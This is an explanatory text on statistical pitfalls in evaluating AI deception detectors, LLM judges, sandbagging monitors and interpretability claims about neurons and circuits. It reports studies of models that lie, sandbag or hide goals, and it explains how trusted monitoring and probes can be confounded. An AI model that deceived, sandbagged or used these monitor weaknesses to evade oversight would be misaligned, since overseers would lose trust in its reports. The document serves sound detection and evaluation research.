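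Assuming that a judge has the same error rates on two models can badly distort a comparison between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

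Fiedler traces the failure to the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the assumed error rates. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the same error rates could not be used to correct both models' scores. Measuring J separately for each model can reveal this problem, but not always. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, J did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still made Gemma appear significantly less accurate. An auditor who compares how often two models deceive, using a judge validated on only one of them, runs the same risk.

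### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, needs human labels for a random sample of the cases being studied. It uses the average difference between the human and judge labels in that sample to correct the judge's overall rate, without estimating sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose the judge flags 10% of 5,000 unlabelled cases. People label another 300, drawn at random from the same population, and find 18 positives (6%), while the judge flags 36 (12%). The judge's rate was six points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 10% − 6% = 4%. Equivalently, the judge flagged 12% of the sample but 10% of the larger set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many positives, so the method lowers the human estimate from 6% to 4%.

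That adjustment trusts the judge fully. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies it by a weight λ, which is higher when the judge's labels predict the human ones better:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in sample)

If 16 of the 18 positives were among the 36 that the judge flagged, the best λ is about 0.4 and the estimate is 5.2%. The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and judge labels. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

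effective labels = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of labelled cases and *N* is the total number of cases. In this example ρ² is 0.36, so the 300 labels are worth about 450.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen formula whenever the judge is better than chance. They then compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for 10% of the cases. The 90% intervals for the share of votes a model won were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. But the textbook formula would give intervals only 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so the judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing.

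Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it allows the labelled set to have a different share of positives from the cases being studied. When they simulated such a difference, prediction-powered inference was biased and Rogan-Gladen was not. Prediction-powered inference is better when the labels come from a random sample, but only Rogan-Gladen is valid for a specially built set, and only if the judge's error rates are the same there as in the cases being studied. Neither method works well for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 cases, since a random sample of 300 will usually contain no positives.

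PPI++ was originally guaranteed never to be less precise than the human labels alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that this guarantee holds only for large samples, because the method also has to estimate λ from the human labels. For normally distributed data, they show that PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. Using the same labels to estimate both λ and accuracy also tends to make the confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels into halves avoids this problem but raises the required correlation, to 0.35 for 20 labels.

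Arawjo modified the weighting to make it more stable with few labels, and recommends at least 30 labels per condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum. Adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at those labels would make the correction underestimate the judge's errors.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when strong models judged much weaker ones. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use today's models to evaluate more capable ones.

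### What high agreement leaves out

Most researchers who validate a judge report how well it agrees with people instead of correcting its output. Simple percentage agreement has the same flaw as accuracy: when positives are rare, a judge that never flags anything scores well. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two labellers would reach if each flagged cases at random at their own usual rate. The judge that never flags has a κ of 0. By a common convention, κ values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial agreement".

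Kappa does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. The table describes two imaginary judges that label the same 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which are deceptive.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts flagged | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Honest transcripts flagged | 0 of 900 | 100 of 900 |
| Agreement with correct labels | 95% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.62 |
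| Estimated rate of deception | 5% | 20% |

Both judges in the table reach substantial agreement, but one estimates the true rate of 10% as 5% and the other as 20%. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that agrees with the truth a share *a* of the time can misstate a rate by at most 1 − *a* in either direction. Both judges err by exactly that much. If the direction of the error can differ between models, a judge with 95% agreement can reliably rank two models only if their true rates differ by more than ten percentage points.

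Significance tests on a judge's raw scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that did not differ, where a test should produce a significant difference 5% of the time. With a biased judge whose κ was 0.81, the rate was about 37%. For ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is likely because a judge with little random error agrees closely with people, but the low error also makes any small, consistent preference for one group easier to detect.

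Arawjo also reproduced the problem with 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Six LLM judges scored the essays, and their average score agreed with human raters at κ = 0.66 on a random sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from trained raters, who had scored all the essays, did not (p = 0.47). Prediction-powered inference, which combined the judges' scores with only the 120 sampled human scores, also found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that a well-validated judge can produce a false finding, but not how often this happens.

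Perfect agreement on a small sample is weak evidence too. A judge that matches people on all 30 labelled cases could still be wrong on 10% of new ones. Prediction-powered inference would treat such a judge as flawless, so Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false alarm and one imaginary miss per condition to the labelled set.

Annotators can agree on a label that misses a problem. Two careful annotators who applied MASK's rule to the church assistant's answer about rodents would both label it honest, and their κ could be 1, even though the answer contained invented reassurances.

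## Control tests in which there is nothing to find

Even with perfect labels, the engineer's probe might score well for reasons unrelated to deception. The engineer can check for this with a control test, which runs the whole method on material where there is nothing to find. The material might be transcripts with randomly assigned labels, a network with random weights, or two sets of honest answers, depending on which explanation the engineer wants to rule out.

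### The best of 40 useless probes

A language model has dozens of layers, and nobody knows beforehand which one will suit a deception probe. Suppose the engineer trains a probe on each of 40 layers, tests all 40 on the same 50 transcripts (25 deceptive and 25 honest) and reports the best score. Suppose too that the probes have learned nothing, so each has a 50% chance of classifying any transcript correctly. The standard deviation of one probe's accuracy is then

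√(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 7.1 percentage points

If the probes' errors are independent, the highest of 40 scores lies on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the best probe is therefore

50% + 2.16 × 7.1% = 65%

The best probe has a 99% chance of reaching 60% accuracy and a 12% chance of reaching 70%. If it classifies 33 of the 50 examples correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 52% to 78%. The interval excludes chance only because it is calculated as if the engineer had tried a single probe.

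| Useless probes tried | Best score expected, 50 test transcripts | 200 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 55% | 52% |
| 40 | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| 300 | 70% | 60% | 55% |

Probes on neighbouring layers usually make similar errors, because each layer changes the activations only a little. If the scores of any two probes have correlation ρ, the best probe's excess over 50% is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best of 40 would then score about 61% at ρ = 0.5 and 55% at ρ = 0.9. But engineers usually vary more than the layer. Trying different training prompts, or averaging the scores over different tokens, adds to the number of attempts.

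Choosing the highest-scoring probe also inflates measured accuracy when the probes work. If all 40 probes had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best would score about 91% on 50 transcripts.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested lie detectors at 16 depths in each of four models. In Qwen2.5-72B, one detector was near chance over most of the network but reached an average AUROC of 0.852 at one late layer. They had committed to the middle layer before seeing any results, so they report the 0.852 as a result found by searching across layers. If they had reported only the best of the 16 layers, the same detector would have looked successful.

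### Keeping selection out of the score

The cleanest protection is to choose the layer, like the threshold, on the calibration set. An engineer with too few transcripts for that can use nested validation. They divide the transcripts into, say, five parts and set one aside. Using only the other four, they train the 40 probes and compare them by a further round of splitting. They then score the winner once on the part they set aside. They repeat this with each of the five parts and average the scores. The average for useless probes is 50%, however many layers the engineer tries. Different layers may win in different rounds, so the result describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, not one particular probe. All transcripts from a scenario have to stay in the same part, or the probe will be tested on scenarios that were used to train it.

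Vabalas and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, reviewed studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people and found that smaller studies reported higher accuracy. They then simulated the usual practice of tuning a model and scoring it on the same splits of the data. The scores were much too high for small samples and still somewhat too high for 1,000 cases, while nested validation and a separate test set gave unbiased scores at every size. Most of the excess came from choosing the input features on the full dataset before splitting it. A researcher who uses all the data to pick a probe's layer or neurons makes the same mistake.

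Small samples also produce more extreme results by chance. In *Cross-validation failure* (2018), Varoquaux showed that brain-imaging studies with 100 samples have error bars of about ±10 percentage points, and that the variation between cross-validation splits badly understates them. If researchers mostly publish high scores, many published small studies will have scores inflated by chance.

Shuffling the labels measures the effect of selection directly. The engineer assigns the labels "deceptive" and "honest" to the transcripts at random, repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of the best layer, and records the winning score. After *B* shuffles, the p-value is

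p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (*B* + 1)

With 40 independent layers and a best real score of 33 out of 50, about 48 of 99 shuffles would score at least that high, for a p-value of 0.49. Someone who looked only at the winning probe would calculate a p-value of 0.016, the chance that a single useless probe gets 33 or more right. The shuffles leave the activations unchanged, so they also account for the correlation between layers without the engineer needing to know it. If every transcript in a scenario has the same label, the engineer should shuffle the labels of whole scenarios.

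A multiple-comparison correction is quicker but cruder. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests, so one of 40 probes would need a p-value below 0.00125. On 50 transcripts, it would need 37 correct answers (74%), compared with 32 (64%) if it were the only probe tested. The Holm correction applies the same limit to the smallest p-value and slightly looser limits to the rest. Both corrections remain valid when the layers are correlated, but are then stricter than necessary. Neither accounts for attempts that the engineer doesn't count.

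### A network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Standard software found spots in its brain where the signal tracked the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, using random weights so that the model had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. In several layers, they found patterns of activity that correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

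These two results have different causes. The correlations resemble the salmon's, and the researchers don't expect them to survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about its input. The activations for a sentence containing "awful" differ from those for one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn that difference even though the network's weights are random.

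The right comparison for a probe on a trained network is therefore the same probe on a random one. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained sentiment probes on every layer of the ordinary BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the ordinary model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers differed statistically from the random copies. A third test examined whether a small model, Pythia-160m, represents the locations of places. Its input layer, which holds the representations of single tokens, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Later layers improved on that only slightly, though by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead of random ones.

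The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example for a deception probe |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The score is high because of a small sample or an uncounted search over layers |
| Misspecification | No linear probe can separate the lies well, so even the best one is a poor description of the model |
| Non-identifiability | Several probes that respond to different things fit the data equally well |
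| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The probe can read deception from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the model uses that information |

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and control tests can handle much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem because better error bars don't resolve it. For a probe, the remedies are to restrict what it can fit or to test it on cases where the competing explanations predict different scores.

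*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes other controls besides random weights, including randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained version of the model, rotating the activations at random and shuffling the labels. Each removes something different. Randomising one block shows what that block contributes. A random rotation tests claims about individual neurons, but it doesn't test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate to match. Several of these controls need no more than one extra run of the model. Even 20 random draws allow a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048.

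Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced the practice of giving probes a meaningless task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising, and subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. If a probe does well on both, its accuracy on the real task may come from its capacity to memorise rather than from anything in the model's activations.

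### Random directions on Liars' Bench

A linear probe scores a transcript by measuring how far its activations lie along one direction, so another control is to pick directions at random. Al Zami and colleagues did this on *Liars' Bench*, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses, all written by the four models under test. Like MASK, it labels lies by contradiction.

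In the hardest of the seven datasets, a model's response to a hazardous question denies knowledge that the model has demonstrated elsewhere. Al Zami and colleagues built a detector by having Llama-3.3-70B answer questions as various deceptive and honest characters, then using the difference between the two groups' average activations as the detector's direction. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.912 on the hazardous questions, but 2.5% of 1,000 random directions through the same activations scored above 0.926.

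Most of the lies were denials of knowledge (125 of 139), but few of the honest answers were (135 of 2,000). A rule that flags every denial without looking at any activations therefore has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 6.75%, which gives an AUROC of 0.916. The network's activations differ so much between denials and substantive answers that many random directions separate the two, and so also separate most of the lies from most of the honest answers.

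To remove this clue, the team kept only the replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The role-play direction's score fell to 0.721, just inside the range of random directions, which now ended at 0.733. A second detector scored 0.793, with an interval from 0.728 to 0.852. To build it, the team had asked Llama questions that it could certainly answer and others that nobody could, made it reply to all of them with the same denial, and used the difference in activations between the two groups as a direction.

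That is better evidence of a signal about knowledge, but the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may respond partly to topic. The direction beat the random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

The team used random characters as a control too. They had added ten characters, most of them about knowing or not knowing things, to an existing set, and the average AUROC over five datasets rose by 0.101. But when they added random characters to random sets, about one in six sets gained at least as much. The ten new characters may therefore have helped for reasons unrelated to what they were like.

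### Detecting the model instead of the lie

Shuffled labels and nested validation don't protect against a confound, which is a second property that correlates with the label. Suppose the engineer takes the deceptive transcripts from one model and the honest ones from another, and the first model always uses bullet points while the second never does. A probe for bullet points would classify every transcript correctly, including those in a separate test set, and it would fall to chance when the engineer shuffled the labels, just as a true deception probe would.

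*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports this confound in detectors of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The detectors were probes on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. When the test mixed text from different models, recall was 89% (95% interval 82% to 94%). When the deceptive and honest text came from the same model, recall was 2% (0% to 8%), a difference too large for sampling error to explain.

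The most informative control used only honest text, yet the probes distinguished one model's text from another's with high accuracy. This shows that the probes had learned differences between the models' text, whereas their low recall alone would show only that they had not learned to detect sandbagging.

Lin and colleagues found a similar confound in trusted monitoring, in which a model that the developers trust rates how suspicious another model's work looks. The ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with whether the answer was correct, so wrong answers tended to look suspicious. Because a sandbagging model gives wrong answers on purpose, a monitor that only detects errors will appear to detect sandbagging. It will also flag unintentional mistakes on hard questions, so the negatives in such a test should include them.

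An alternative method that checks a model's consistency across contexts caught 67% of the sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%, so the signal seems to exist. But if one answer in 100 were sandbagged, only about 12% of the answers it flagged would be sandbagged. Lin and colleagues ask future studies to compare text from the same model, control for correctness and include an honest-versus-honest test.

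Hollinsworth and colleagues met the first of these requirements in their tests on model organisms with hidden goals. Their negatives were the same organism's honest denials of goals it did not have, so the positives and negatives were both denials by one model. Cooney and colleagues, who built most of these organisms, used ordinary control questions as negatives, such as whether the model knew the user's age. The newer probe scored about 0.17 higher than the older one on the AuditBench organisms, but part of that difference may come from the choice of negatives.

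Auditors who question a model can run the same kind of control on a model that lacks the behavior they are looking for. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely answered yes to three, including one about whether its training had taught it to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. Llama-3.1-8B answered yes to six. A yes to one such question is therefore very weak evidence that a model sandbags.

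*Introspection Adapters* (2026) includes a control of this kind. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that enables a model to describe behaviours it has learned. The researchers applied an adapter to two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. The adapter did not describe either model's specific sandbagging behaviour, so the researchers counted how often it reported sandbagging of any kind. It reported sandbagging more often for these two models than for any non-sandbagging model in the comparison. The researchers needed that comparison to interpret the raw rate, but two sandbagging models are still a very small sample.

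### What the text gives away

A fair test of a probe needs a strong text-only baseline, because a probe that does no better than a detector reading only the text has gained nothing from the activations. The denial-spotting rule on *Liars' Bench* is a very simple text-only baseline. LLM judges are usually stronger, and on that benchmark they outperformed the probes overall but failed on the hazardous questions.

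A judge can also find clues where researchers don't expect them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each. The team kept 60 questions that the model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave every question the same reply, in which the model apologized and said it didn't know. This reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the others. Since the replies were identical, a judge that relied on them could do no better than chance. Yet three judges from different model families had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

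The judges seem to have used their own knowledge. Whether a judge could answer a trivia question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, because models learn from similar text and can often answer the same questions. Among only the questions a judge could answer, or only those it could not, its ability to spot the lies was not distinguishable from chance. An activation probe could also exploit the difference between easy and obscure questions, so testing it on identical replies is not enough to show that it detects lies.

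Confounds would also explain why some probes rank new cases backwards. When Al Zami and colleagues trained ordinary probes on one type of lie and tested them on others, the average AUROC on Llama fell from 0.983 to 0.732, and 6 of the 30 combinations scored below 0.5. The standard *Liars' Bench* probe scored 0.12 on the hazardous questions, ranking most honest answers above the lies. EleutherAI ran five probes on a wide range of datasets, and each produced a significantly reversed ranking on at least one dataset.

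Reversing the sign would turn 0.12 into 0.88, but an engineer needs labelled lies from the new setting to know that the sign is wrong. A reversed ranking also doesn't prove that the probe has found a deception signal that changes direction between settings. On the hazardous questions, random directions quite often score above 0.9 or below 0.1, so a probe that responds to the wording of denials could score at either extreme.

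### A contest with hidden test sets

Researchers who try hundreds of detectors need test data that they can't tune on, and a contest can provide it. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) offered $50,000 in prizes for lie detectors. It used datasets from nine independent teams and ranked entries by average AUROC on hidden test sets. Nineteen teams submitted detectors in July 2026. Entrants could try their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, as often as every half hour. One track allowed only conversations with the suspect model and a small LLM judge, while the other also gave access to the model's activations.

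Two EleutherAI researchers, using coding agents for much of the work, built about 290 detector variants. They learned little from the Iris set because the organisers' simplest baseline, a judge that read the transcript, already averaged an AUROC of 0.961 on it. The same judge was near chance on the Notus set, at 0.53 to 0.61. Its average over both sets was 0.758, compared with 0.565 to 0.644 for the organisers' three probe baselines.

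EleutherAI's best detectors averaged 0.926 without access to activations and 0.945 with it. The difference of 0.019 is not clearly due to activations, because the white-box addition was mostly asking the suspect model to assess its own transcript. The team used a probe only when the transcript involved tools and contained no claims that the judge could check.

As the scores approached the maximum, the leading entries differed by a few thousandths. That difference is too small to rank them, because an AUROC of 0.93 on 400 transcripts, half of them lies, has a standard error of about 0.013. In response, EleutherAI assembled 28 other datasets, totaling 6,168 transcripts, to look for detectors that still worked on unfamiliar kinds of lies. On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook them on the white-box leaderboard with a score of about 0.97.

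Scores on the hidden test sets were lower. Al Zami and colleagues compared their detectors with the 30 published white-box entries on eight of the ten hidden datasets (they could not access the models for the other two). The best entry averaged 0.868. Some of the drop from 0.97 probably reflects tuning to the validation sets, but the hidden sets may also have been harder, and we can't tell from two averages how much each contributed.

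One of the eight sets came from *Blood on the Clocktower*, a game of bluffing. No entry scored above 0.610 on it, while the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.625. On the two sets in which models concealed the user's gender, the best entries scored 0.99.

Al Zami and colleagues' main detector adds together the scores from their role-play and knowledge directions. They had fixed it and its settings before reading any test data, and they also reported several alternatives:

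| Detector | Average AUROC on eight hidden sets | Rank among 30 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Main detector, as fixed in advance | 0.657 | 16 |
| Role-play direction alone | 0.705 | 11 |
| Main detector, with the model's reasoning included | 0.758 | 7 |
| Standard probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.784 | 5 |
| Role-play direction, with the model's reasoning included | 0.799 | 3 |

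If they had chosen among these after seeing the scores, they could have reported third place instead of sixteenth on test data that nobody had used for training.

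## Descriptions of neurons and circuits scored against known answers

A probe can detect deception without showing how the model produces it. To learn how, interpretability researchers describe what parts of the network do, for example "this neuron fires on years" or "these attention heads copy the right name". Researchers can score these descriptions the way they score detectors, but for many of them nobody knows the correct answer.

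### A description as a prediction

A neuron outputs a number for each token and fires when that number is above some threshold, often zero. The description "this neuron fires on years" predicts that the neuron fires on every text that mentions a year and on no others. The positives are the texts on which it actually fires. Recall is the share of positives that mention a year, and precision is the share of texts mentioning a year that are positives. A description that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision.

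Researchers often check a description by reading the texts on which the neuron fires most strongly. Take an invented neuron and 10,000 texts:

| | Mentions a year | No year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Neuron silent | 450 | 9,050 | 9,500 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Suppose the 20 strongest activations all come from texts that mention a year. The description then scores 20 out of 20, even if only 150 of the 500 texts on which the neuron fires mention a year (30% recall) and the neuron fires on only 150 of the 600 texts that mention a year (25% precision). A confidence interval around the 20 out of 20 would not correct for this, because the strongest activations are not a random sample. Reading 20 random texts on which the neuron fires would reveal the low recall, since only about six would mention a year. It would not reveal the low precision, which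 depends on texts that mention a year but on which the neuron does not fire.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured the precision and recall of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions scored best on the original project's measure. Even these descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron, described as responding to four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

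The original scores were high because they were calculated from only ten extracts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "2000 and 2001". If one extract in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random extracts contains it is about 0.5%. The description would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though one of the two years it names is wrong.

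They also tested whether the model uses these neurons. In prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts through to the output.

### Two sanity checks for the score itself

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 metrics for scoring descriptions of neurons. In its simplest example, a neuron fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on other animals, so the right description is "pet". However, "dog" gets perfect precision and "animal" gets perfect recall, so neither metric alone identifies the right description. Intersection over union (IoU) does identify it, by dividing the number of inputs that both match the description and make the neuron fire by the number that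 do at least one of these.

Oikarinen and colleagues' two sanity checks generalise this example. Both start from a correct description and the list of inputs that match it. The missing labels test removes a random half of the matches, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates one that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. They passed a metric if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations.

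| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), IoU |
| Fail the extra labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, correlation measured on top and random examples |
| Fail the missing labels test | Precision, difference in mean activation, and the versions of AUROC and balanced accuracy that swap the neuron and the description |
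| Fail both tests | Accuracy, both versions of Spearman (rank) correlation |

The remaining two metrics were borderline. Most failures come from neurons that fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 texts and the description matches exactly those 100. Adding 100 wrong matches cuts precision from 100% to 50% and F1 to 67%. Balanced accuracy falls only to 99.95%, because the wrong matches are a tiny share of the 99,900 texts where the neuron doesn't fire.

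Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores near 0, correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while recall scored 0.67 and correlation on top and random examples scored 0.66. Precision failed a sanity check but still ranked these descriptions fairly well, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.81 for F1. They recommend the five metrics that passed the sanity checks, but warn that cosine similarity is sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

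Even a good metric can't make up for missing test cases. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data, the description "Tom" will score perfectly despite being too broad. In an informal check of some features, about half the descriptions were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

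Generating new texts from a description can expose this error. *SAEExplainer* (2026) cites a feature whose published description was "web development instructions". Texts generated from that description did not activate the feature at all, while texts about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. But generated texts all match the description, so they can't show what else activates the feature, and a description that is too narrow would pass.

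### Circuits and their unknown answers

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is built from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. A circuit is a set of these components and the connections (edges) between them that supposedly carries out a task. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

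Researchers look for circuits by activation patching. They run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one that changes the answer. Then they rerun the original prompt with one component's activation copied from the altered run. If the output shifts towards the other answer, the component matters. To test a whole circuit, they replace everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

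faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model on the chosen score, but it doesn't prove that the circuit is the true one. Training adjusts weights to improve the model's predictions and leaves no record of the resulting algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that two incompatible explanations can both score well on interventions.

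### Networks with a built-in circuit

Researchers can get a known answer by writing the algorithm first. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. For this program, Tracr builds an MLP block that marks each x with a 1 and an attention head that averages the marks. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method finds those two components.

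Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own reserved part of the activations. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between two inputs at matching parts of the network and the known program, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's. They also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those parts still affected the output.

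The collection has 86 networks. On the 16 main ones, ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time if patching them has little effect, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits that researchers had found by hand did not show which method was better. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the roles of 163 components in 84 of these networks, which makes it possible to score written explanations of what each component does.

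The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on ordinary models, using faithfulness, and on one network with a built-in IOI circuit. On that network, it reports AUROC over edges, counting the true circuit's edges as positives. The second column of figures below shows how far circuits of various sizes are from perfect faithfulness on GPT-2 Small.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance from perfect faithfulness, GPT-2 Small (0 is best) |
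|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations (a gradient-based approximation) | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Two methods that were almost equally faithful on GPT-2 gave opposite results on a different network whose circuit is known, where exact patching did worse than random scores. Because only one of the two networks has a known circuit, the comparison is a reason for caution about faithfulness scores, but it doesn't measure how reliable they are. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it used fewer examples, or because it tested each edge separately when edges work together.

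Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find circuits in these networks won't give faithful results in large language models. Success is weaker evidence about how a method will do in a language model, because each network is very small and performs one task, whereas a language model performs thousands with the same weights. A method can also fail because of a peculiarity of these networks. The gradients in the 16 main networks were unusually small, possibly because of how the team trained them, and this may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

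### The same model, different circuits

Without a known answer, researchers can at least check whether a method finds the same circuit twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2026) did this for EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and completing a date range with a later year. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, reran the whole search on each, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

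| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same kind of source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

At an index of 0.561, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. New prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, which is surprising because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data. A circuit may therefore change less with fresh examples than the 0.561 implies.

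Part of the instability comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 and found that it often varied across inputs by about half its average size. The faster approximations added more noise, often making the variation larger than the average effect.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In one Llama model, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with the most typical circuit was less than 0.1. But on IOI, all the circuits in that comparison were very small and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. They were poor explanations, so their disagreement with each other is less troubling. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

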